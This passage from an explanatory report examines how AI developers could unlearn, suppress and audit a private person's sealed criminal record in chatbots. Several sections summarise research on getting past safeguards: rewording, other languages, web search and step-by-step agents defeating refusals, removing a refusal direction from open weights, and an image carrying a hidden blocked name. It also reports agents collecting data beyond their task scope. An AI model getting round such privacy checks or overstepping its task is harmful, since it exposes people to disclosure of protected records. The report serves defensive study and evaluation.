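- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If it is zero, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1 and the formula allows no difference in ratio.
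- $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare cases that break the ratio.

Suppose 2% of retraining runs would produce a model that names the offence, perhaps by a lucky guess. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, at most 2.3% of unlearning runs may do so. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 5.5%. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the formula multiplies the 2% by about 22,000, so it sets no effective limit. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) cites advice from the inventors of differential privacy that $\varepsilon$ should not exceed 1 and that values above 10 protect too little.

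### Methods that retrain

The simplest method is to delete the pages from the training data and train a new model. By definition, this removes all of the pages' influence, because the new model wasn't trained on them. But it doesn't control what the new model will output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still produce a particular number after the developer has removed every page containing it.

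A method called SISA reduces the amount of retraining:

1. Before training, the developer splits the data into separate shards, and each shard into slices.
2. It trains one model per shard, adding a slice at a time and saving a copy after each.
3. To answer a question, the system combines the outputs of all these models.
4. To remove a page, the developer returns to the copy saved just before that page's slice and retrains only that model from there.

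SISA gives the same guarantee as full retraining. But according to Al Mahmud and colleagues, using more shards means that training and every answer require more computation, and the combined system performs worse. The saving from retraining only the affected shards also disappears as requests accumulate. If 300 pages to be removed were scattered at random across 100 shards, about 95 shards would contain at least one, and the developer would have to retrain nearly everything.

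A developer also can't add SISA to a finished model. Bogen and colleagues give Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, as an example. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that later versions of the method split only the data for small components that a developer trains on top of a base model. That wouldn't help Ms R., whose pages went into the base model.

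*DP2Unlearning* offers a compromise. The developer first trains a base model with differential privacy, either by adding random noise during training or by replacing revealing words in the text with similar ones. It keeps this protected model and trains a copy further on the original data to recover the lost performance. When a deletion request arrives, it trains a new copy of the protected model on the original data without the unwanted records. In experiments, this came close to full retraining with about half the computation. The method also provides a guarantee whose strength depends on the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$. This method too requires planning before the first training run.

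### Methods that change the finished model

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on each text, which is its surprise, $\ell(x;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Gradient ascent raises the surprise on the forget set $D_f$ by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big].$$

Surprise keeps growing without limit as the probability of a sentence approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. A crime report also consists mostly of ordinary words, such as "court" and "store", that the model needs for other text. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated requests lower the probability of the same common words until the model can no longer use them properly. Developers usually add a second term to the loss that rewards good predictions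 on text they want to keep.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the damage by comparing the model with a copy of itself from before the unlearning. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability in the original model and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. If $r$ is the ratio $p_\theta(x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, each update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1, so the two methods make the same change. With $\beta = 1$, once a page is a tenth as likely as it was, the multiplier is 0.18. The updates shrink as the page becomes improbable, so they do less damage to the rest of what the model has learned.

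The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that NPO makes a model forget more than gradient ascent does for the same loss of usefulness. Giving more weight to the retained text at first improved both usefulness and forgetting, but further increases weakened the forgetting.

Other methods change a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer from the text it is given. One of them, RMU, trains the model to shift its activations on the forget set towards a fixed random direction while keeping those on retained text the same. The model is then largely unable to process the forgotten material.

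Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, adapt the idea to named people. They compare the model's activations for prompts about one person with those for prompts about others, and treat the difference as that person's signature. They weaken the signature while the model runs, then train a small set of added weights to reproduce the resulting behaviour permanently.

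Editing a fact means changing the weights that link a subject to one statement about it, so that the model gives a different answer. Qiu and colleagues point out that editing, unlike unlearning, needs a new answer to replace the old one. This is a problem for Ms R, because writing in "no conviction" would build a false denial into the weights. "Unknown" is honest enough, but the model would have to give that answer however a landlord words the question. An edit aimed at one association also leaves the pages' other effects on the model unchanged.

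| Method | Possible with a model already trained? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes, by replacing the model | Exact |
| SISA | No | Exact |
| Protected base model | No | Approximate, as strong as the chosen $\varepsilon$ |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | None |
| NPO | Yes | None |
| Changes to activations | Yes | None |
| Editing a fact | Yes | None |

For the last four, the developer can only point to tests on whatever questions somebody thought to ask.

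### Three pages out of twelve

Suppose Ms R. searches for her own name, finds three of the twelve reports and sends their web addresses to the developer. The developer completely removes the effect of those three pages from the model. The other nine still mention her shoplifting conviction, so the model may still repeat it.

The formal definition may even require an unlearned model to state the conviction. Suppose 90% of retraining runs without the three pages would produce a model that states it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the second line of the formula requires at least 81% of unlearning runs to do the same, so a method that stopped the model from ever mentioning the conviction would not meet the definition.

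Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case experimentally in *DUSK*. They wrote five documents about invented professors, each in a different style. Sixty professors appeared in all five documents, and each document also had twelve of its own. They trained one Llama model on all five documents and another on only four. On facts found only in the omitted document, the first model scored 83.8 out of 100 and the second scored 5.2. On facts that the other four documents also contained, the scores were 98.6 and 98.3.

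*DUSK* trained its model on each document five times, whereas the twelve pages about Ms R.'s conviction are a tiny part of a web collection of billions. If the chatbot has barely memorised the conviction, unlearning three of the twelve copies might be enough to remove the fact. But she could not know that in advance.

Deleting data and removing a fact are therefore different goals. Yoon and colleagues argue in a position paper that only deleting data should count as machine unlearning, because the forget set is a definite list and retraining without it provides a definite standard. Removing knowledge about a person is a matter of policy, since somebody has to decide how far the removal extends. If a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. A developer that removes Ms R.'s conviction would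 likewise have to decide whether the model may say that she appeared in court in March 2016. Yoon and colleagues would call removing the conviction suppression or editing, and would judge it by whether the fact stays hidden.

Many researchers do treat it as unlearning. Qiu and colleagues describe removing everything a model holds about a person as a growing branch of the field, and as much harder than removing particular texts. In their view, a model retrained without the data can't serve as the standard for large language models, because retraining one is generally infeasible. They instead count unlearning as successful if the model no longer memorises the contents of the forget set and keeps everything else. The position paper accepts that keeping a fact out of answers is often enough, and that a retrained model may not be what the people affected want.

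For a sealed record, removing the fact is the better goal, since Virginia closed access to the conviction and not just to three web pages. The stricter definition is still useful, because the developer can put every page that states the conviction into the forget set and aim for a model that was never trained on any of them. The developer would first have to find the nine pages Ms R. missed. Searching the training data for her name near the word "shoplifting" would probably find most of them, along with a few pages about other people.

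Even a model trained without any of the twelve pages could give a landlord a harmful answer. According to the position paper, a retrained model may make something up because it lacks the evidence, so it might say that Ms R. committed a burglary. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a user supplies some details about a person in the prompt and the model infers something sensitive from what it has learned about similar people.

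### How well the methods work

Researchers compare methods on shared tests, which differ in what they ask the model to forget and in whether they use a retrained reference.

| Test | What the model should forget | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Yes, though some scores ignore it |
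| RWKU | 200 famous real people, without access to the original training text | No |

TOFU comes closest to the formal definition. Researchers first train an existing model on the invented authors, so they know exactly where it got each fact. They can then make the reference by repeating only that short final stage of training. The main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the reference favour correct answers over wrong ones to the same degree.

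Mahmood and colleagues' method reached a forget quality of 0.99 with a tenth of the authors forgotten, meaning the test found almost no difference between the unlearned model and the reference model. Its usefulness score matched the reference's 0.62. After they used the method on real people, Llama 3.1 8B named the person in about 1% of its answers to ordinary prompts. With indirect or reworded questions, the researchers still recovered information about the person 20% of the time, down from 64% before unlearning.

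That is a large reduction, but one attempt in five still succeeds. Four earlier methods left the rate between 54% and 75%, although they were not designed to withstand such questions. The new method was also unreliable on some small models. A DeepSeek model with 3 billion parameters still gave the person's name in 46% of its answers on average.

A good score on the MUSE benchmark can be misleading. A model treated with the method from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored about 1 for reproducing word for word the news articles it was meant to unlearn. The reference model, retrained without them, scored about 20, presumably because any model can guess some of the wording of a news story. The lower score is what a publisher who wants the text gone would hope for, but it also shows that the model doesn't behave like one that never saw the articles.

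The choice of score can change which method ranks highest. In matched tests on TOFU described in Xu and colleagues' survey, one method strongly suppressed the forgotten material but differed from the reference in ways that lowered its privacy score. It ranked above a rival once privacy was excluded from the overall score.

Most tests remove everything at once, but real requests arrive one after another. *FIT to Forget* tested models on 300 successive requests to remove invented personal details, copyrighted text and harmful content. In the table, a score of 1.00 for forgetting or keeping means a perfect match with a model trained only on the material to be kept. The last column shows the percentage score on a set of school maths problems. The results are for Llama 3 8B after all 300 requests.

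| Method | Forgetting | Keeping the rest | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 50.8 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing other answers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 53.0 |
| FIT, the paper's own method | 0.73 | 0.71 | 57.0 |

Gradient ascent scores zero for forgetting because it overshoots, damaging the model's recall of retained material and its arithmetic along with everything else. FIT avoids this by skipping text that repeats earlier requests, choosing a gentler or harsher method for each request, and changing only the quarter of the model's layers that matter most to that request. On a larger model, Qwen3 14B, FIT's forgetting score was 0.89 after 300 requests. Three hundred is few compared with the 47,000 delisting requests Google used to receive each month.

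The developer may also no longer have the pages. Some researchers have a language model generate a substitute forget set, though Xu and colleagues warn that someone must check that it matches what the original model had learned. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores a summary of each person in a separate memory while the data are still available. On request, the developer deletes the summary of the person concerned and briefly retrains the model. Full retraining took up to 54.8 times as much computing time. But the experiments covered tasks such as recognising facial features, and the method still needs the retained data. Fan and colleagues do not claim that it removes everything.

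### When removed knowledge comes back

Developers and users often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's usefulness, 21% of the knowledge meant to be forgotten remained at full precision, and 83% remained after compression to 4 bits per weight.

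*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains why compressing a model can undo unlearning. Compression rounds every weight to the nearest value on a fixed scale, and the steps on a 4-bit scale are about 16 times as large as those on an 8-bit one. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the model. If the steps are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3. When this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is largely the same as a compressed copy of the original.

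Newer methods hold up much better under compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting survived both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that its method consistently reduced the amount of knowledge that returned. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale*, the score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles rose by 9 points under compression, to 28.8, but stayed below the retrained reference's 35.4. Compression therefore looks like a problem developers can mostly solve, provided they test the model in the form people will use.

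Further training is harder to guard against. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then trained it further on harmless questions and answers, none of which asked for those authors' full names. Afterwards, the model could give the names again when asked. The form of the sentences mattered more than their subject, although earlier research had blamed training on related topics. After one gradient-ascent run, material about the same authors restored nothing, while questions that merely had the same structure restored names within a few updates. The researchers suppressed the effect by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning.

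This could matter when a company adapts a general model for tenant screening, because it might train the model on thousands of entries that give a name, an offence, a court and a date. None would mention Ms R., but they would closely resemble the sentences the developer had tried to remove. Whether the model would then output her conviction again is untested, but the TOFU result is a reason to check before selling the product.

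Recovering some forgotten facts doesn't show that unlearning failed, though. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) found that even a model retrained without the forgotten facts recovered some of them after further training, presumably because they could be inferred from related facts. The experiments used a simpler kind of model that stores networks of linked facts. They suggest that a fair test should give the unlearned model and the retrained reference the same extra training and count only the difference in what they recover.

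### Damage to other people, and leaks

Unlearning Ms R.'s conviction could also remove true facts about other people. *DUSK* tested nine combinations of methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and all of them damaged the model's knowledge of facts it should have kept. On facts that the remaining documents still contained, scores fell to between 33.5 and 74.0, compared with 98.3 for the retrained model. The models also still scored between 24.3 and 55.1 on facts they should have lost, compared with 5.2 for the retrained model. General abilities hardly changed, so most of the harm would not have shown up in a standard test of them.

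Some of that damage was built into the experiment, because Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score for facts found only in the remaining documents fell below 70. A more cautious developer could stop earlier, but the model would forget less.

Unlearning probably poses the greatest risk to people who resemble Ms R. in the training data. If a chemist has the same name, lowering the probability of what follows that name could make the model worse at describing the chemist's work. If one of the reports mentions Ms R.'s brother, gradient ascent on the whole page also lowers the probability of facts about him. A developer can reduce these effects by applying the method only to the words that state the conviction and, if it knows that the chemist and the brother exist, by including them in the text it wants to keep.

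Unlearning can also reveal what it was meant to hide. According to Xu and colleagues' survey, comparing the versions of a model from before and after unlearning can show what the developer removed, which is a particular worry when the developer has published both. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that someone can work out which category an image-recognition model has unlearned even without the earlier version.

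A chatbot that writes fluently about every stranger but produces nonsense about Ms R. would draw attention to her, as a selective refusal would. This is a practical reason to care about the retrained reference, because a model that resembles one trained without her pages would treat her like anybody else it had never read about.

Removal requests also need checking. The survey describes attacks in which people submit false or excessive requests to damage a model, and others that use unlearning to remove the model's refusals. A developer that accepts requests from the public would therefore have to confirm who is asking and whether the pages are about them.

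### Cost and use

Gradient ascent and NPO need only a short extra round of training, but the developer then has to test whether the model has been damaged and whether the removed knowledge returns. Retraining one of the largest models for a single person would cost far too much. The most reliable option for Ms R. is to leave all twelve pages out of the next model's training data, if the developer can find them, but this doesn't change the model people use in the meantime.

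Most of the evidence also comes from models much smaller than the leading chatbots. *FIT to Forget* tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Mahmood and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. In their tests, unlearning sometimes worked more cleanly in larger models than in small ones of the same family. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about models many times that size.

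Developers can also block answers that mention a person, which is easier than unlearning but leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could do this.

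## Can refusal training and filters keep a record out of answers?

A developer that can't remove Ms R.'s conviction from its model can still try to stop the chatbot from stating it. This is called suppression. Unlike unlearning, it can also cover convictions that the chatbot finds by searching the web.

### Where each method acts

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on example questions and preferred answers until it usually declines a certain kind of question. A run-time instruction is text that the developer, or a company using the model, places before every conversation, such as "do not report whether private individuals have criminal records". Filters are separate programs that check the user's question, the draft answer, or the pages a search returns.

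| Method | When it acts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Before release | Questions unlike the training examples |
| Run-time instruction | At the start of each conversation | The same, and a company using the model may leave it out |
| Question filter | Before the model starts to answer | Innocent questions that lead to the conviction |
| Answer filter | Before the answer reaches the user | Hints, and names in an unusual spelling |
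| Retrieval filter | Before the model reads a page | Convictions that the model memorised or invented |

Developers already combine training and filters to guard against other dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safety training, classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can interrupt an unsafe answer, and scans that block some outputs in real time. The classifiers focus on sensitive domains, and the card mainly discusses cybersecurity and biology. A developer could in principle build a similar classifier for criminal records.

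For Ms R., the retrieval filter has an advantage over the others, because a model can't repeat a page it never received. But if the filter drops all twelve reports, the model may tell the landlord that it found nothing. This would be misleading, because the system found the reports and removed them before the model could see them. The developer would still need to attach the general notice that the chatbot doesn't report minor records of private individuals.

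### Building the training examples

A model trained only on examples of refusing will refuse too much, so the developer needs pairs of similar requests, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design for testing. For both requests, the model gets the same instruction not to disclose confidential information about third parties. One request is to send somebody private information about a third party, and the other is to send a harmless professional update.

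Pairs for a rule about criminal records might look like this:

| Decline | Answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Does my applicant, Ms R., have a record?" | "Does the candidate for county treasurer have a record?" | The person's public role |
| "What did the court convict Ms R. of in 2016?" | "How many shoplifters did the court convict in 2016?" | Whether the answer identifies anyone |
| "Open this link and tell me what she did." | "Summarise the report I've uploaded." | Whether the user has supplied the text |
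| "Has my neighbour ever been arrested?" | "I have a sealed conviction. Must I tell a landlord?" | Whose record it is |

The third pair follows OpenAI's 2025 rules, which let a model transform sensitive material the user has directly provided. OpenAI reasons that the model adds little risk when the user already has the text. In OpenAI's example, the model correctly turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. A link doesn't count as providing the material, so the model may not use one to fetch something it would otherwise withhold.

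The examples in the left-hand column should include many people with no record at all. If every refusal concerned someone with a conviction, the model might learn to decline only when it recalls one, and a refusal would reveal that the person has a conviction. Using invented names in most examples would avoid training the model on more copies of real convictions. Some examples should be in other languages, come late in a long conversation, or include search results that already mention the offence.

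The preferred answer can be more than a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a shift from training models to refuse outright to training them to give "safe completions", which help as far as the safety rules allow. The model could, for example, explain to the landlord how to order a formal check.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Users found a few more such names, including Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

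The cause was a hard-coded filter outside the model, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The filter stopped the output before it reached the user, who saw an error message. Benj Edwards, who wrote the report, said in a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that the filter dates from April 2023, after a defamation settlement with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood went to prison for bribery, and Edwards said the filter was meant to stop it from inventing things about people.

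OpenAI confirmed that its internal privacy tools had flagged David Mayer's name. In a statement quoted by Mind Matters, it said ChatGPT sometimes "does not provide certain information about people to protect their privacy". OpenAI lifted the block on his name within days, but several other names still triggered an error. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the company would not explain why.

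Techdirt suggests that the block on the name David Mayer may have been for a theatre historian who had been confused on terrorist watch lists with an ISIS member who sometimes used that name. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is right, a filter meant to protect one man from mistaken identity also applied to the many other people who share his name.

The filter also exposed the people on its list, because anyone could type in names and see which ones broke the chat. Observers then guessed why those names were blocked. Scorza had said publicly that he filed a right-to-be-forgotten request, as ZME Science points out, and others may have too. Being exposed this way matters little to a well-known professor, but a landlord could ask the chatbot for a limerick about Ms R., watch it stop, and conclude that she had something to hide.

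People could also use the filter to disrupt others' chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, wrote "David Mayer" in faint letters on a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, according to Kowatek's copy of the Ars Technica article *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*.

A developer could avoid the worst of this by blocking a name only when the draft answer links it to an offence, and by checking the whole answer before showing any of it. A user who asked for the limerick would then receive it, and one who asked about Ms R.'s record would see the general notice.

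### Asking the developer to remove something

OpenAI now has a form for these requests. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* invites people to apply, with or without an account, if information about them in ChatGPT's answers is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate". The applicant must send:

- the personal details that appear;
- links to chats that show them;
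- detailed reasons for removal;
- proof of identity and a contact address.

Staff then weigh privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. For criminal convictions, the factors include how much time has passed, whether the information reflects the outcome of the case, and whether the public still has an interest in it. Information from an official source doesn't have to stay available indefinitely. The page doesn't mention sealed or spent records, but most of these factors favour Ms R., a private person with one minor conviction from ten years ago.

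She may not be able to support her request with a chat that mentions the conviction. OpenAI also ties the process to privacy laws such as the GDPR and reserves the right to decline, so a Virginian has less to rely on than a French applicant. A successful request stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI does not promise to delete it from the model. The twelve pages also stay in search engines and in other companies' chatbots.

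How often these requests succeed is unknown. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) says the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, denied 12,728 (1.7%), and answered in under 72 hours on average. These look like requests from users about their own accounts, since the only reason OpenAI gives for a denial is that the account could not be verified. OpenAI publishes no separate count of requests to remove someone from ChatGPT's answers, which would involve much harder judgements.

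### Name lists and general rules

A list of blocked names works tolerably for six people. It gets worse as states clear more records. Suppose a share $p$ of the population is on the list, and $n$ people have a certain name. If clearing has nothing to do with names, the chance that the list blocks that name is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The chance that any one person with a blocked name is actually on the list is $p$ divided by that figure. With 1% of the population on the list, the results are:

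| People with the name | Chance that the name is blocked | Chance that a person with the blocked name is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1% |

A list of names to block would include nearly every common name, and most of the people affected would have no record to clear. If someone has a rare name, a block would almost certainly reveal that they have a cleared record. Adding a town or date of birth to each entry would make matches more accurate, but it would also make a block more likely to reveal whose record was cleared.

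A general rule, which the CNIL also prefers, avoids both problems. An answer filter can check whether a draft attributes a minor offence to any private individual. It might make different mistakes, such as treating a school-board candidate as a private person or a serious assault as a minor offence.

The developer could still keep a short list of people whose cleared records are for offences the rule counts as serious, and match each entry on more than a name.

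### How well the rules hold

OpenAI's own tests are encouraging but limited. They use deliberately difficult conversations in several languages that run over many turns. On the personal-data part, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the faster version of GPT-5.2 gave no disallowed answers and that the slower "thinking" version avoided them 96.6% of the time. GPT-5.1's thinking version scored 93.1% in the same table, although OpenAI had reported 100% for it a month earlier. Scores of 96.6% and 93.1% match one and two failures in 29 conversations, so the test may be very small. It also doesn't penalise a model for refusing too much. The equivalent table for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, has no row for personal data.

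Web search seems to weaken refusals badly. Chen and colleagues asked commercial models to profile 30 consenting computer scientists. Without search, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and GPT-4o 10%. With search, all three rates fell to zero. Perhaps the models had learned to decline to recall personal details, but treated summarising a web page as a different task.

Google's Deep Research tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests. The same model refused only 3% when Chen and colleagues ran it inside their own profiling agent, which splits the work into small steps, such as writing a search query or extracting facts from a page. Few of these steps look objectionable on their own. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

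Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap when models could act. They gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, including attempts to obtain protected records. They made each request once in plain chat and once with software tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden action when it had tools. The versions with tools also told the model which tool to use, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

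The study also tested run-time instructions. The table shows how often a request refused in chat still led to a forbidden action under a neutral instruction and under one that stressed safety.

| Model | Neutral instruction | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% |

An instruction is clearly worth adding, but a developer can't assume it will work on a given model. Command R's low figures are less impressive than they look, because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and took a forbidden action every time it did.

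An agent may also decline to mention something after reading it. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents and found that all of them collected data outside the scope of their task, in 7% to 52% of cases. The agents that completed more tasks generally collected more. Even if a tenant-ranking tool declines to mention a conviction it has read, the conviction could already have affected the ranking.

Rewording a question or asking it in another language can also recover material that a model had apparently forgotten, according to several studies cited by Yoon and colleagues. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of models that process images and text, found that refusal rates differed considerably between languages and between types of private information. A rule that works in English may therefore fail when a landlord asks in Spanish. Das and colleagues' audit of agents showed that persistent questioning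 is another weakness.

There is less evidence about legitimate questions that privacy rules block. One hint is that Google's tool refused to profile academics whose publications and university posts are meant to be public. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied refusals in general by asking models to do harmless tasks while playing different kinds of people. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, models wrongly refused 15% of the time on average, though individual models ranged from 0% to 87%. When the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, the average was 1.4%. Questions about crime are probably closer to the offensive-text task.

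A model can give safer answers without refusing more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. But those results cover many subjects, and no published test seems to measure unsafe answers or needless refusals for questions about old convictions.

### When hiding the record is enough

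Virginia's sealing law is also a form of suppression, because the state keeps the file. A chatbot that reliably declines to report Ms R.'s conviction treats her much as the law does, even though the conviction may still be in the model's weights. She needs landlords and employers not to learn about it from the chatbot, and a rule that keeps it out of nearly all answers to ordinary questions would achieve most of that.

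Suppression falls short where the law requires deletion, since a filter would then be only a stopgap until the developer retrained the model.

It also fails once a developer publishes the weights, because users can then drop the filters and the run-time instruction, and can remove the refusal training too. Earlier research traced refusals to a single direction in a model's activations, which a user can delete. But when Gupta and colleagues tried this on five models, refusals became less common in three and more common in the other two. A little further training can also bring suppressed material back. For a model that anyone can download, leaving the twelve pages out of the training data is much safer than relying on refusals.

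A retrieval filter covers only the search tool it is attached to. If a letting agency connects the model to a different search service, its searches will return the reports about Ms R., and only the model's training and any filter on its answers can keep them from the landlord. The developer could contractually require the agency to keep an answer filter, but a landlord can still type her name into a search engine.

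## How could anyone check that a cleared record is being honoured?

Suppose Ms R. asks the developer to remove her conviction, and a month later it replies that it has done so. The reply could mean any of four things:

- the developer has deleted the twelve pages from its training data;
- it has removed their influence from the model's weights;
- its chatbot doesn't state the conviction;
- its systems don't use the conviction when they make decisions about her.

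Any of these can be true while the others are false. Xu and colleagues argue in their survey that each outcome needs its own evidence, and that an untested claim is unsupported. According to a 2025 EDPB paper on people's data rights, erasure from an AI system involves deleting both the personal data used in training and their influence on the model.

Most outsiders can check whether a cleared record is being honoured only by asking the chatbot questions. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without its filters and examine its activations. Normally, only the developer has the training logs, which record the data used at each step.

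| Claim | Questions only | Weights | Training data and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pages are gone from the training data | Weak hints | Slightly better hints | The auditor can search for them |
| Their influence is gone from the weights | Can disprove the claim but not prove it | The same, with stronger tests | The auditor can check how the developer made the model |
| The system doesn't state the record | The auditor can measure this directly | Not enough alone, because filters and search are separate | Little help |
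| The system doesn't use the record | A paired test, if the auditor can submit files | The same test | Little help, though records of past decisions may show a pattern |

### Counting answers

An auditor who wants to know whether the chatbot states Ms R.'s conviction can ask about her many times and count the disclosures. If each answer has a probability $p$ of disclosing the conviction, the chance of seeing no disclosure in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

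$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 3,000 test answers discloses a cleared record, the upper limit on the disclosure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 real questions would lead to about 10 disclosures on average.

| Answers, none disclosing the record | Highest plausible rate | Average disclosures in 10,000 real questions at that rate |
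|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single disclosure in 3,000 answers would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The limit applies only to questions like the ones the auditor asked. Suppose the auditor uses plain questions in English, but 1% of real questions are in another language or include part of an old article, and the chatbot discloses the conviction in 20% of those. It could give 3,000 clean answers in the test and still disclose the conviction in 20 of 10,000 real conversations. Trivial rewordings of one question also give the auditor less information than the formula assumes, because the answers will tend to be the same. The best sample would come from real questions asked by landlords and employers, but only the developer has those.

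A low average disclosure rate can also include people whose records the system always reveals. If the auditor asks one question about each of 3,000 people and sees no disclosure, the upper limit on the average rate is again 0.1%, but the system could still reveal the records of one person in every thousand whenever anyone asks. Among 100,000 people with sealed records, that would be 100 people. A fair audit therefore needs to cover many people, with many questions about each.

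The auditor should run the test with web search on and off, since the chatbot may have memorised the conviction or may find it online. A pass holds only for the time of the test, because a new version of the model, a change to a filter or a newly indexed page could lead the chatbot to reveal the conviction later.

### Comparing Ms R. with other people

Suppose the auditor switches off the filters and asks the model 300 times what crime Ms R. committed in 2016, and it answers "shoplifting" 15 times. It might have memorised the articles, or it might be guessing a common offence. The auditor can check by asking the same question 300 times about invented people with similar names and ages in similar towns. If the model answers "shoplifting" 14 times for them, it is probably guessing. If it gives that answer 60 times for Ms R. and 14 times for the invented people, it has almost certainly learned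 something about her.

A lucky guess by the system harms Ms R. as much as a memorised answer does. All 15 answers therefore count against a claim that the system doesn't state the record, even if they aren't evidence that her pages still influence the weights.

Auditors can also use controls to check whether a chatbot's refusals reveal that someone has a cleared record. An auditor who counted only disclosures would miss a chatbot that declined questions about people with cleared records more often than questions about others.

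The auditor can find different mistakes by asking about real namesakes. If a chemist shares Ms R.'s name, the system might attribute the shoplifting to the chemist or refuse to discuss her work. Namesakes and other real people are also better controls than invented people when search is on. Nobody has written about the invented people, so the filter on search results would have nothing to remove and the auditor would learn little about the filter.

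### Was a page in the training data?

Someone with access to the training data can search it for the twelve web addresses, Ms R.'s name and distinctive sentences from the reports. The search should cover back-ups and the cleaned copies that developers make before training, and allow for reworded versions. A record that the developer deleted twelve files doesn't rule out other copies.

Without that access, an auditor can try membership inference, which tests statistically whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version measures how surprised the model is by the text, because models tend to be less surprised by text they have trained on. But a model also finds a dull, predictable police notice unsurprising if it has never seen it. Better versions allow for this by training other models, some with the text and some without, and comparing two probabilities:

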